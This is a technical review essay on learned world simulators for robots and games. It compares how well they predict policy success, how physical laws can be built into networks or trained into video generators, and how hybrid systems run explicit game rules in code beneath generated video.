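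The situations a learned simulator handles well thus depend on what people happened to record. *MiraBench* attributes the milk carton's imaginary lift to training videos in which robots mostly succeeded. A physics engine may model the carton less realistically, but it applies the same equations to failed and successful grasps. More varied recordings don't necessarily help. *PlayWorld* (2026), a learned simulator for robots, made its worst predictions when trained on data from people playing with the robot. The paper suggests that the people's movements were too unlike those of the policies being tested.

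Whether a use can tolerate errors depends mainly on who checks the result before anything relies on it and whether a person or program gains from the errors.

### Games and film previews

Games benefit most clearly from coverage. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that players eventually exhaust the places and events that designers have prepared, while a generator could keep making new ones. It would also let people create games without building three-dimensional models. Inconsistencies, such as a mug that changes colour, do little harm in a game about wandering through a dream.

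Errors matter more in a game with locked chests, scores or opponents, because players have a reason to look for them. Yu and colleagues list weak physics, inconsistent scenes and poor logical reasoning as objections to their own proposal. They assign objectives, rewards and penalties to a separate module that supplies the designer's rules. This module would run mainly on language models, which can also misapply rules, so separating the rules from image generation doesn't guarantee that they are applied correctly.

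Film previews can tolerate more errors from a video generator because the director watches each clip before deciding anything, and the clips aren't used in a game or to train a program. Before shooting a chase, for example, a director can quickly generate versions with a low and a high camera to compare. If a car changes shape, the crew can discard the clip and generate another.

The preview becomes unsafe when the crew uses it to answer a physical question, such as whether a car can clear a gap. A generated car may land safely because cars usually do in films, so an attractive clip may make a dangerous jump look reasonable. The stunt team needs measurements and a calculation based on the car's real speed and mass.

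### Training robots on generated data

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built separate learned simulators for tasks such as grasping a mug and threading a rope through clips. For each real task, one person made about 600 short recordings in around six hours. People then steered the simulated robot by remote control to produce demonstrations, and the team trained policies to imitate those demonstrations.

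For two of the policies, generated demonstrations were about as useful as the same number of real ones. Diffusion Policy averaged 87.9 per cent when trained on generated data and 90.3 per cent when trained on real data. ACT scored 76.2 per cent with generated data and 73.6 per cent with real data. With only ten real trials for each task and data mixture, these small differences could be due to chance. A larger policy, π0.5, scored only 73.1 per cent with generated data, compared with 88.8 per cent with real data. The team calls all these results comparable, but a gap of almost 16 points would matter to anyone choosing data for π0.5.

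This kind of training tolerates errors fairly well because a person performs each demonstration and can see when the mug behaves strangely. The policy copies the person and isn't rewarded for exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, lacks this protection. If the simulator shows a mug sticking to an open hand, the policy may learn not to close its hand. Trials on a real robot would reveal the fault, but only after training.

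### Predicting how well a robot will perform

Developers also use learned simulators to compare policies before trying them on a robot. Real trials are slow. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. In a simulated trial, the policy chooses an action, the simulator generates the next camera image, and the policy responds to that image. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

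Several studies from 2026 report close agreement between predicted success rates and those of real robots. They measure it with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. *PlayWorld* reached 0.88 over a range of policies. Wang, Syed and colleagues obtained values between 0.85 and 0.99 on four tasks, with starting positions drawn from the same range as the training data. *ProWorld* (2026) reached 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, while two other simulators, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, reached 0.33 and 0.67 on the same combinations.

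*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 for six policies. That test was easier in one respect, because the simulator received all of each policy's actions in advance. The policy never had to respond to a generated picture, so an early error in the video couldn't change its later actions.

Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. On the line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results, a policy that actually succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores about 19 per cent, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores about 84 per cent. Before its developers added examples of failure to the training data, the weaker policy would have scored 26 per cent. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both simulators it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality. *GroundedDream* (2026) measured two learned simulators against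 a conventional one and found that they overestimated weak policies most, which made weak and strong policies harder to tell apart.

Training can reduce this bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a conventional simulator. The model it started from had often shown tasks being completed after failed grasps. Using fewer denoising steps makes generation faster but can undo such gains. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the robot policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some simulators limited to two steps, although OpenVLA did better on the real robot.

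*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test for seven learned simulators. It used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, as the reference and ran five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks. Success rates from a second RoboTwin run had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the first. The best learned simulator reached 0.60, the next best 0.26, and two had negative correlations. The 0.94 shows that the differences between the policies were stable enough for a good simulator to reproduce. It doesn't show that RoboTwin predicts real robots well, because the test compared RoboTwin with itself.

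These correlations are much lower than those in the studies with real robots. Three of the five policies were versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data, and similar policies are harder to rank than very different ones. The results may also reflect how well each simulator had been adapted to RoboTwin. Still, they suggest that a correlation of 0.95 in one laboratory may not hold for another robot or set of policies.

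Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the learned simulators showed policies failing at the right stage of a task. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of the reference trials and failed while placing it in 16 per cent. In the DreamDojo simulator, these figures were 6 and 46 per cent. A developer who relied on it would work on placing blocks when the main problem was picking them up. Across all tasks, no learned simulator's correlation for the stage of failure exceeded 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the second run of RoboTwin.

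The learned simulators were also poor at predicting when a small change would make a policy fail. In one scene, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. In 95 per cent of such comparisons, the simulators underestimated how much the success rate changed. Such errors make a policy look more robust than it is, which is dangerous if the robot works near people.

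Learned simulators are more useful for drawing up a shortlist. Mei and colleagues also consider the simulators' rankings more informative than their exact success rates. Suppose a laboratory has 50 versions of a policy and wants 50 trials of each. At 25 trials an hour, testing them all on a real robot would take 100 hours, while testing only the five that a learned simulator ranks highest would take ten. The laboratory would save 90 hours but might miss a good version that the simulator ranked too low.

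The shortlist will also tend to include policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. The five shortlisted versions therefore still need real-world trials, including some with the bottle turned a little further.

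## Building rules into a network or training it to follow them

Developers can prevent some of a learned simulator's errors by designing the network so that it can't break a given rule, whatever its weights. They can also train it to break the rule less often. A rule built into the design holds even before training, when the weights are random, and on inputs unlike any in the training data.

### Forces that cancel in pairs

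Conservation of momentum is one of the easiest laws to build in. A physics engine does it by giving colliding bodies opposite pushes, and a learned simulator can do the same. The network predicts one force for each pair of bodies, and the program adds it to one body and subtracts it from the other. If F_ij is the force on body i from body j, then

F_ij = −F_ji

for every pair, so the forces sum to zero and the total momentum stays the same.

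For example, with three balls on a line, an untrained network might predict a force of 3 newtons on ball 1 from ball 2, −1 on ball 1 from ball 3, and 7 on ball 2 from ball 3. Including the equal and opposite forces, the net forces are 2, 4 and −6 newtons. These add up to zero, so they can't change the total momentum, even if the individual forces are badly wrong.

To conserve angular momentum, the forces between two bodies must also point along the line joining them. Equal and opposite sideways pushes at the ends of a rod cancel as forces but still set the rod spinning. *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects* (Wang, Numerow and colleagues, 2026) builds both conditions into a simulator called MomentumGNN. For each edge of a mesh, the network predicts a single number, the size of a push or pull along that edge. Pushes along the edges of a flat sheet of cloth can't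 move it out of its plane, so the network also predicts impulses that bend the cloth by changing the angle between neighbouring triangles. These impulses don't change the total momentum or angular momentum. The simulator adds gravity and other outside forces separately, using ordinary arithmetic.

The team compared this design with MeshGraphNets, an earlier network that predicts each point's acceleration without this constraint. They deformed a model armadillo and released it from rest with no outside forces, so its total momentum should have stayed at zero. With MeshGraphNets, the armadillo quickly gained momentum and rotated out of the scene. With MomentumGNN, it stayed in place while its limbs swung, although the network had trained only on simple blocks and sheets. MomentumGNN ran at 12 frames per second, compared with 14 for MeshGraphNets and 2 for a conventional solver.

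The constraint does not determine how large the forces should be. MomentumGNN could still make a ball too stiff or let a cloth pass through itself while keeping the total momentum correct.

### A conserved energy that may be the wrong one

Energy needs a different design. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski set out the best-known version in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), though researchers had tried to learn such models in the 1990s, according to *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022). The network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs one number, H, which plays the role of the total energy. The program doesn't ask the network for the motion directly. It calculates the motion from the slopes of H, using Hamilton's equations:

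dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which H changes is then

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The two terms cancel for any smooth function H, so the motion conserves H whatever the network's weights are. Training adjusts H until the calculated motion matches the recorded motion.

But H is the network's own estimate of the energy, as *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics* (2025) points out, and it can be wrong. Suppose the true energy of a body on a spring is (p² + q²)/2, and the network has learned (p² + 1.1q²)/2, which describes a spring 10 per cent too stiff. A body released from rest at q = 1 has a true energy of 0.5 and a learned energy of 0.55. The learned energy stays constant, so when the body passes the centre, where q = 0, p²/2 is 0.55 and the true energy has risen to 0.55. The true energy falls back to 0.5 at the far end of the swing.

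Larger errors in the energy are possible even when the network predicts motion well. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) explains that training matches the slopes of the energy, and small slope errors can add up over a long distance. If the slope is 0.01 too high everywhere between two points 100 units apart, the energy difference between them is off by 1.

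The proof also assumes continuous time, while a program moves in steps. With explicit Euler, a simulated spring would gain energy at every step even if the network had learned H perfectly, as it would in an ordinary engine. And some systems should lose energy. Greydanus and colleagues trained their network on recordings of a real pendulum, which lost a little energy to friction, but the network kept the energy roughly constant.

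The design still helps when a system fits its assumptions. In a pendulum test from *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025), an ordinary network drifted further from the true motion and energy with each swing, while the Hamiltonian network stayed close to both. According to *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025), such networks have typically learned systems with few variables. A game with hundreds of colliding objects has many more variables, and most of its collisions lose energy.

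### Symmetry and projection

A symmetry constraint ensures that a network predicts equivalent outcomes for equivalent scenes. For example, if R rotates a whole scene s, a network f with rotational symmetry satisfies f(Rs) = R f(s), so rotating the scene before simulating it gives the same result as rotating it afterward. Designers can achieve this by giving the network only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change, and having it predict forces along directions already in the scene. A network without this constraint has to learn the symmetry from examples, so Wang and colleagues trained MeshGraphNets on randomly rotated copies of its data.

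The constraint rules out a ball that bounces correctly towards the north and badly towards the east, but still allows one that bounces equally badly in every direction. It can also be too strict, because gravity acts in one direction. If a designer forgets to rotate gravity along with the scene, the network will treat a cup on a table and a cup on a ceiling as the same case.

Projection lets the network predict any state, then replaces the prediction with the nearest state that satisfies the constraint. Suppose two one-kilogram balls have true velocities of 1 and 5 metres per second, so their total momentum should be 6 kilogram metres per second, and a network predicts velocities of 2 and 5. The nearest pair with the right total is 1.5 and 4.5. The total is now exact and the overall error is smaller, but projection has made the second velocity wrong when the network had predicted it correctly.

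*RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao et al., 2026) uses projection to keep solid objects rigid. Its network predicts where a few points on each object will go. A standard algorithm finds the rotation and shift that best fit those predictions, and the program moves the whole object accordingly. A mug therefore can't bend or stretch, even when the predictions are bad. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) describes a similar step.

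Correcting a network's output afterwards can leave the motion looking wrong. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the velocities from MeshGraphNets to give the right momentum, a falling cloth drifted less but buckled unnaturally. In another test, a robotic hand threw a beach ball at a basket. The ball veered off course with plain MeshGraphNets, hit the backboard with the correction and went in with MomentumGNN.

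| Design | What holds whatever the weights | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite forces along the line between two points | Total momentum and angular momentum, if no outside force acts | Size of the forces, energy, overlaps |
| Motion derived from a learned energy | The learned energy, in continuous time | Whether it is the true energy, error from the time step |
| Rotational symmetry | A turned scene gives a turned result | The result itself |
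| Projection onto rigid shapes | The shape of each object | Where the object goes, whether it overlaps another |

### Learned simulators and contact

None of these designs keeps two objects from overlapping, so learned simulators have to learn contact from examples. Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced Graph Network-based Simulators in 2020, mainly for liquids and other materials made of particles. These simulators link nearby points, and MeshGraphNets applied the same idea to cloth and other meshes.

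According to *Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), links between points work well for liquids and soft bodies but poorly for rigid ones, because the corners of a rigid mesh are often far apart. A large tabletop may have only four corners, so if a ball lands in the middle, none is close enough for a link and the network receives no information about the contact. FIGNet (2023) links the faces of the meshes instead.

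RiCo covers each object with up to 1,024 surface points and gives each point information only about the nearest surfaces of other objects. The network then combines the information from all of an object's points to predict how the object will move. Ouyang and colleagues tested RiCo on simulated scenes with 3 to 10 objects of varied shapes. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors after the simulators had run on their own output. FIGNet's figures come from a later team's version.

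| Simulator | Position error after 50 frames | Position error after 100 frames | Orientation error after 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGNet (2023) | 14.1 cm | 51.6 cm | 25.0° |
| HOPNet (2025) | 4.7 cm | 17.6 cm | 17.9° |
| RigidFormer (2026) | 5.0 cm | 16.1 cm | 15.3° |
| RiCo (2026) | 3.2 cm | 11.1 cm | 9.5° |

The errors have fallen quickly in three years, but they still grow during a rollout. Doubling the number of frames multiplied every simulator's position error by 3.2 to 3.7.

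RiCo also reduced overlaps. The reference engine's trajectories contained some, so Ouyang and colleagues counted only the excess. Objects in RiCo's rollouts overlapped something in 11.0 per cent more of the time steps than in the reference, and the average excess depth was 2.2 millimetres. For HOPNet and RigidFormer, the figures were over 40 per cent and over 26 centimetres.

A low position error does not ensure few overlaps. With 512 points per object instead of 1,024, RiCo's position error was almost the same (11.2 centimetres), but the excess overlap more than doubled to 23.4 per cent. It rose by a similar amount when the team removed the input showing which side of a nearby surface each point was on. A developer who checked only the trajectories would have missed both increases.

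RiCo's results were mixed outside its training range. It predicted spheres better after training on varied shapes than after training on spheres alone. When trained only on spheres, it had a position error of 17 centimetres on varied shapes. In scenes with 270 objects, the position error was at most 3 centimetres after 120 steps, but most of the collisions came later, and after 360 steps the error was 71 to 84 centimetres.

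The team then trained RiCo only in simulation and tested it against recordings of real billiard balls. After 100 frames, its position error was 27 centimetres, compared with 18 for a physics engine. Part of both errors probably comes from the camera's estimates of where the balls started. Even so, the engine was clearly more accurate, at least on a task whose equations are well known.

### Why momentum is harder to constrain in pixels

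To keep total momentum constant, a program needs a list of the bodies and the mass and velocity of each. RiCo and MomentumGNN receive separate objects or meshes with known masses. A video generator receives colour values or compressed codes, which aren't divided into bodies.

Conservation of momentum holds for bodies and can't simply be applied to pixels. A rule that kept the total movement of pixels constant would forbid a ball from rolling out of sight behind a sofa, because its pixels disappear even though its momentum stays the same. It would also forbid the camera from turning, which moves every pixel while the furniture stands still.

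A developer could add another network that finds the bodies and estimates their masses and velocities. But a hollow steel ball and a solid one can look identical, so the masses would be guesses. Any constraint would apply to these estimates. If the network missed a ball, the constraint wouldn't cover it. If the constraint acted on an internal list of bodies, the decoder could still draw a ball away from its listed position.

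Researchers have paid less attention to physics than to control. Wang and colleagues surveyed 200 works on world models and found that 17 per cent had physics as a main contribution, while 62.5 per cent had controllability. Researchers who work on the physics of video generators mostly try to teach the generators physics through examples or rewards.

### Training on video from an engine

In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues added about 51,000 rendered clips to the real footage used to train a video generator. The clips showed people dancing and exercising, or a camera moving around an object. The researchers also trained a separate network to learn the artificial look of the rendered clips, and used it to steer the generator's output away from that look.

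The results depended heavily on how the team filmed the rendered people. With randomly placed cameras, bodies collapsed in 87 per cent of the generated clips of human motion. The share fell to 42 per cent with front views only, and to 23 per cent with front views and shots that followed the person. Simpler rendering halved the success rate for gymnastics, from 83.3 to 41.7 per cent. The engine keeps a character's arms attached from every camera angle, so its guarantee was equally strong in all the rendered clips. The generator learned more from those that looked like ordinary footage, but bodies still collapsed in some of its own clips. The tests also concern the shape of bodies and objects rather than laws of motion, and Zhao and colleagues say that their model still lacks a deep understanding of physics.

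Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, trained the open video generator Open-Sora to follow a single law, free fall, using 5,000 two-second simulated clips of falling objects. Its average position error on 361 videos of real objects fell from 0.175 to 0.076, compared with 0.174 for OpenAI's Sora. The same training did not produce comparable results when it started from random weights, so the generator's earlier training on ordinary video also mattered.

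The team then added rewards for matching the simulated clip's motion, depth or object outlines. The motion reward reduced the position error further, to 0.067. But on simulated scenes with familiar objects, it also made the generated outlines less accurate, reducing their overlap with the true outlines from 0.165 to 0.122.

Li and colleagues also tested greater heights and distances from the camera than the training clips contained. The average error in the time to reach the ground rose from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds. A fall from 2.5 metres, the greatest height tested, takes only 0.71 seconds. The generator had therefore learned falls like those in its training clips better than it had learned the law h = ½gt², which holds for any height.

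Another test used pictures in which an object could be small and near or large and far away. The fall time depends on which it is, so repeated runs should produce a range of times. The researchers worked out the correct distribution of times for 50 pictures and generated 128 clips from each. The falls they examined in detail were physically possible, but the distribution was wrong for all 50 pictures. A developer who used this generator to estimate how often a falling cup lands before someone can catch it would therefore get the wrong answer, even if every clip looked correct.

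### Rewards for obeying a law

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, wrote part of their reward, NewtonRewards, directly from an equation. Another network estimates the velocity v of each part of the picture from one frame to the next. Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount in each frame, so

v_(t+1) − 2v_t + v_(t−1) = 0

Training penalises the square of the left-hand side. The equation doesn't contain the value of gravity, so a ball that accelerates steadily upwards also satisfies it. An empty scene satisfies it too, and when the team trained with this penalty alone, objects began to vanish.

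To stop this, Le and colleagues added a second reward, which they call mass conservation. It compares visual features of the generated clip with those of a simulated one. The reward favors clips in which the object stays visible and keeps its appearance, but it doesn't measure mass.

Using both rewards improved five measures by an average of 9.75 per cent over a generator trained only on the same 50,000 simulated clips. The team also tested higher and faster throws, steeper ramps and changed friction, all outside the training range. In these tests the acceleration error fell from 6.15 to 5.16, a larger improvement than inside the range, but it was still 70 per cent higher than the error of 3.04 inside the range.

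Constant acceleration doesn't cover collisions. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) handles them by rewarding a generator for matching real recordings. Software tracks the centre of each marked object and measures its distance from its position in the recording in every frame, giving extra weight to frames around collisions. The generator makes 20 versions of each clip, and training makes the versions with above-average scores more likely. When the average score is poor, training also teaches the generator to reproduce the real clip.

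On a test set of about 50 videos, the average position error fell from 163 pixels for the original Wan2.2 to 15 for PhysRVG. Much of this gain came from giving PhysRVG five input frames, which reveal the object's speed, while Wan2.2 received only one. Zhang and colleagues' own model before reward training is a fairer baseline, and reward training still cut its error from 46 pixels to 15. Giving extra weight to collisions hardly changed the average.

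The PhysRVG paper describes its physics knowledge as "strictly applied", but its results don't support a claim that strong. In some clips the objects change colour after a collision, and in another a second ball appears when the first one turns. Neither error lowers the reward, which measures only the path of the marked objects. PhysRVG also extended pendulum motion from clocks and single balls to a playground swing, but the paper shows this only as an example and doesn't measure it.

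Gains are smaller on tests of more varied events. In *ProPhy*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added modules for different physical phenomena, such as burning and reflection, to a small version of Wan2.1. On 600 prompts, the share of clips that were both physically plausible and faithful to the text rose from 24.8 to 26.5 per cent. On the 180 hardest prompts, it rose from 5.6 to 7.2 per cent, or three more clips.

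All these methods change how often a generator breaks a rule. Training lowers the average penalty over the clips the generator produces. If a broken rule adds a penalty of 1 and a correct clip adds none, an average penalty of 0.01 means that one clip in 100 still breaks the rule. The software that measured the motion during training doesn't run when someone uses the generator, so nothing checks a frame before it appears on the screen.

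### Proving what a trained network will do

In formal verification, a developer tries to prove that a trained network follows a rule for every input in a given set. The developer writes a specification that defines the set of inputs and the condition the output must meet. A program called a verifier then searches for a bound, a limit that the output provably can't exceed for any input in that set.

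Suppose a tiny network predicts the angle of a chest's lid in degrees. Its inputs are the player's push p, between 0 and 10 newtons, and k, which is 1 if the player has the key and 0 otherwise. It computes

a = max(0, p + 40k − 4)

b = max(0, p − 5)

angle = a − b

The specification might be that the angle stays below 2 degrees for every push from 0 to 10 newtons with k = 0. A quick method bounds a and b separately. Without the key, a is at most 6 and b is at least 0, so the angle is at most 6. This bound is true but too loose to prove the specification, because a and b never take those two values at the same push.

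A more precise verifier splits the problem at p = 5. Below that, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the angle is at most 1. Above it, the angle is (p − 4) − (p − 5), which is 1. So without the key, no push in the range opens the lid more than 1 degree.

Proving that a trained network follows a rule is difficult because each max(0, …) unit has two cases, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove several properties of networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 such units. Newer tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly for very small changes to a single picture. The larger version of the video generator Wan2.2 has 14 billion parameters and runs several times to denoise one clip. In a rollout, the verifier would also have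 to carry its bounds from frame to frame, and they tend to become looser each time.

A developer would struggle to write down the rule that no object vanishes from a video, even with unlimited computing power. The rule would need to cover every sequence of frames that shows a room, and no formula separates those sequences from meaningless pixels. A verifier can instead check small changes to one recorded clip, but those changes cover very few of the rooms a player might enter.

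The condition on the output is just as hard to write. A mug may correctly disappear from the picture when someone puts it in a cupboard or the camera turns away, and a sugar cube may dissolve in tea. To distinguish these cases from errors, the specification must refer to facts that the pixels don't contain. It also needs a test for whether a mug is visible, which in practice means another network. A proof would then show only that this second network keeps detecting a mug, and the network could be mistaking a smudge for one.

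RiCo needs no verifier for the same rule because its program carries a fixed list of objects from one step to the next, and the network's predictions cannot remove an object from it.

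## Running explicit rules beneath generated pictures

RiCo's fixed list of objects is ordinary code that the network cannot change. Developers can extend this idea to a whole game by keeping the rules in code and using a network only for the picture. In a hybrid simulator of this kind, explicit code decides what happens and a neural network draws it. The engine's loop then becomes

s' = f(s, a)

o ~ p(o | c(s'), earlier frames)

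The first line is the same as in a game engine. In the second, c converts the new state into an input for a video generator, such as a sentence or a rough animation. The ~ means the picture o is still a random sample, so it may not match the state.

*Marionette* (Meng, Li et al., 2026) illustrates the reason for this division with *Minecraft*, where players can build logic circuits from a material called redstone. Whether a lamp is lit depends on the state of the circuit, not on the pixels around the lamp. A generator can therefore draw a convincing frame with the lamp wrongly on, while a few lines of code would compute the lamp's state correctly every time.

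### One turn in the Stateful Harness

Zhang and colleagues published the Stateful Harness in October 2026, in the same paper as WorldState-Bench, their test of whether hidden facts change what a generator shows. To set up a game, the user supplies a picture and a description of the world. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and edits programs, then writes the game's definition in a small typed language. "Typed" means that every variable has a declared kind, so the software can reject a definition that sets a character's stamina to "purple". Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the state and the action, and an effect. For the chest, a rule might be:

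guard: the action is "open chest" and has_key is true

effect: set the chest to open and report the event "the lid opens"

The software checks the definition and freezes it before play begins. Two records then hold the state. A ledger lists facts such as stamina, possessions and progress, and a rough three-dimensional scene represents people and objects as labelled boxes on flat ground. The software builds the scene from the first picture and sets the scale by assuming that people are 1.7 metres tall.

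Suppose that a player without the key tries to open the chest. The turn has five steps:

1. The program checks the guards and settles the outcome before any new frame exists. The chest stays locked, and the event is "the lid rattles".
2. The program updates the boxes and renders a preview, a short grey animation that shows the layout and the camera's movement.
3. A compiler turns the event into text by filling in slots for the actor, the action, the target's reaction and the required final state. It uses no language model, so the same event record always gives the same text.
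4. The video generator receives the text, the preview and the last frame of the previous clip, and produces about five seconds of video. The team used MiniMax-H3 without retraining it.
5. A vision-language model examines the clip and proposes changes to the state. The program accepts only changes that fit the rules. If the clip shows an open lid, the program logs a drawing error and the chest stays locked.

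### What the harness adds to the same generator

On the 50 pairs in WorldState-Bench, the harness scored 92 per cent. MiniMax-H3 alone scored 32 per cent when given only the rule and 64 per cent when the text also stated the ending. On the stricter test, which rules out any appearance of the forbidden ending, the harness scored 90 per cent and MiniMax-H3 alone scored 0 and 4 per cent respectively.

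The harness runs the same rules that define the correct endings, so its code can't produce a wrong one. The four failed pairs must therefore result from errors in drawing or judging. Each test lasted only one turn, so the fifth step did not affect the score. The version tested used the first frame but not the grey preview.

Most of the second gain therefore probably comes from the compiled text. The ordinary prompts contained both branches of the rule, so they also described the forbidden ending. The compiled text does not need to mention that ending, because code has already determined the outcome. When the ordinary prompts stated the required ending, 53 per cent of MiniMax-H3's clips showed both endings, compared with 1 per cent of clips in the harness.

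Another AI model, Qwen3.8-27B-VL, judged the clips. In a check on 102 of them, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 91 per cent of the time on the ending and 86 per cent on whether the forbidden outcome appeared. The raters agreed with one another 90 and 81 per cent of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a person. But it disagreed with the raters about as often as the harness still failed, so the true score could differ from 92 per cent by several points, though that is much less than the gap between 32 and 92.

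Zhang and colleagues also show three longer episodes, of 11, 15 and 29 turns. In one, a traveller's stamina falls to zero, the game allows only slow walking, and a rest restores stamina to 60. The team did not score these episodes. In the single-turn test, 95 of 100 clips passed the stricter standard. At that rate, and with independent errors, a 29-turn episode would have a 23 per cent chance (0.95^29) of containing no drawing error. Drawing errors would not by themselves change the traveller's stamina, because the program calculates it from the rules.

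The prompt has to explain how to use the grey preview. On WBench, a broader benchmark, giving MiniMax-H3 the preview with an ordinary prompt lowered its overall score from 74.2 to 67.1, apparently because it copied the preview's crude shapes and clay-like surfaces. The harness, which instructs the generator to use the preview only as a guide to layout, scored 77.9.

### Other ways to divide the work

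In their July 2026 survey, Li and colleagues found that researchers had used explicit game states mainly in datasets and tests, and had hardly begun to build them into generation. Several systems from that summer and autumn use explicit states in generation, in quite different ways.

In *Programmable World Model* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes rules that a small engine executes. The engine stores each character or object as a box with a position, a size and an orientation, along with facts such as health. For every frame, a fixed program projects the boxes into the camera's view and draws three maps that line up with the pixels. The maps show which individual occupies each region, what kind of thing it is and which way it is moving. The direction comes from the box's own velocity, so a parked car counts as still even when a turning camera moves it across the screen.

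The boxes are deliberately crude. To make a character fall, the program only has to tip a box over, and the generator fills in the movement of the arms and legs. A more detailed model would give tighter control, but the program would have to animate every limb.

On 50 combat clips, the number of living characters on screen matched the engine's count in 94 per cent of sampled frames. Two other generators, which received the events as text, matched it in 41 and 32 per cent. Of 50 deaths, 98 per cent appeared in the video, compared with 8 and 58 per cent for the other two. An AI judge produced these figures, and for each death it only had to find a dead character in one of three frames, so a clip in which the wrong character died would pass.

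*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a framework in which a coding agent can keep changing the rules during play. If a player assassinates a city's ruler, for example, the agent might add rules for patrols and for the succession. Ordinary code then runs the rules many times a second, because using a language model to do so would be too slow and expensive. A "proxy video" of simple moving shapes, at a quarter of the final picture's width and height, gives the generator positions and camera movement, while text describes appearance. After further training on five hours of *Grand Theft Auto V*, MiniMax-H3 followed such videos in the examples shown, but the paper offers only visual evidence of this.

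*StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the game's state explicitly but has no written rules. Its network was trained on a *Street Fighter* game to predict five numbers alongside the frames: the timer, and each fighter's health and skill meter. Inside the network, the numbers and the picture influence each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 82.3 per cent of *StatePlay*'s clips followed the game's mechanics, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best generator trained on the same clips without the numbers. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the figures were 78.3 and 59.7 per cent.

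StatePlay's predicted numbers were wrong by about 5 per cent of their scale on average. An error of that size hardly matters for the length of a health bar, but a match ends at exactly zero health, and the same error could put a fighter with 3 per cent left at zero.

Marionette also learns how its state changes, but adds written rules. Its state consists of 276 numbers that describe the skeletons of a hunter and a monster. A pair of networks predicts the next state, a fixed program calculates where each joint appears on screen, and a video generator adds the appearance. Without the written rules, the two fighters drifted 21.2 metres apart, compared with about 5 metres in recorded play, and part of a body was below ground in 34 per cent of frames.

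Meng and colleagues corrected the state with two rules. One cancels any movement that would take the fighters more than 6 metres apart. This left them 5.1 metres apart at the end, but cancelling steps makes their feet slide slightly more. The other lifts a sunken character back to the surface, which reduced the share of frames with a body part below ground to 11 per cent, close to the 8 per cent in recorded play. A foot can still sink because this rule acts on the skeleton's root, its central reference point. Applying a constraint directly to the state worked better than training the network with a penalty for breaking it, which the team had also tried, because training improved other goals at the constraint's expense.

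| System | What holds the state | Who writes the rules | What ties the picture to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful Harness | A ledger and a scene made of boxes | A coding agent, before play | Compiled text, the previous frame and an optional preview |
| Programmable World Model | A small engine with labelled boxes | A coding agent, from the user's instructions | Maps aligned with the pixels |
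| Code World Model | A program and its variables | A coding agent, before and during play | A proxy video and text |
| StatePlay | Five predicted numbers | Nobody, since the network learns from recordings | Connections inside the network |
| Marionette | 276 predicted numbers | Nobody for most motion, with two rules from the developers | A skeleton video from fixed geometry |

Genie 4 also pairs its generator with a language model, Gemini, which plans events and checks them, but Google DeepMind describes no fixed rules that a program executes. Gemini may well predict that a player without a key can't open a chest, but its prediction could change when the player words the request differently. In the harness, a coding agent interprets the designer's sentence once, and the harness then applies the same guard to every attempt.

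### Following the guarantee from rule to screen

A hybrid simulator can guarantee that the chest stays locked in its state without guaranteeing that the player sees a closed lid. Several steps connect the state to what the player sees, and some are more reliable than others.

Code does exactly what its author wrote, which may not be what the designer meant, as the box-riding agents in hide-and-seek showed. A coding agent may also misunderstand the designer. The harness can check that a definition is well formed, but not whether the agent overlooked a window through which the player can reach the treasure. In Code World Model, the agent can also replace a rule during play, so a designer who wants a permanent rule has to put it where the agent can't change it.

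The harness and Programmable World Model update the state exactly, at least for discrete rules. The harness also lets a language model suggest dialogue, but the program checks that the rules allow each suggestion and uses a default if the suggestions keep failing. StatePlay and Marionette predict even the state update, and only Marionette's two added rules are certain to apply.

The conversion from state to instruction is also exact, in that the same state and camera always give the same instruction, but the instruction leaves out details. "The lid stays shut" doesn't specify where the chest is in the room, and a box around a person doesn't show what they are wearing.

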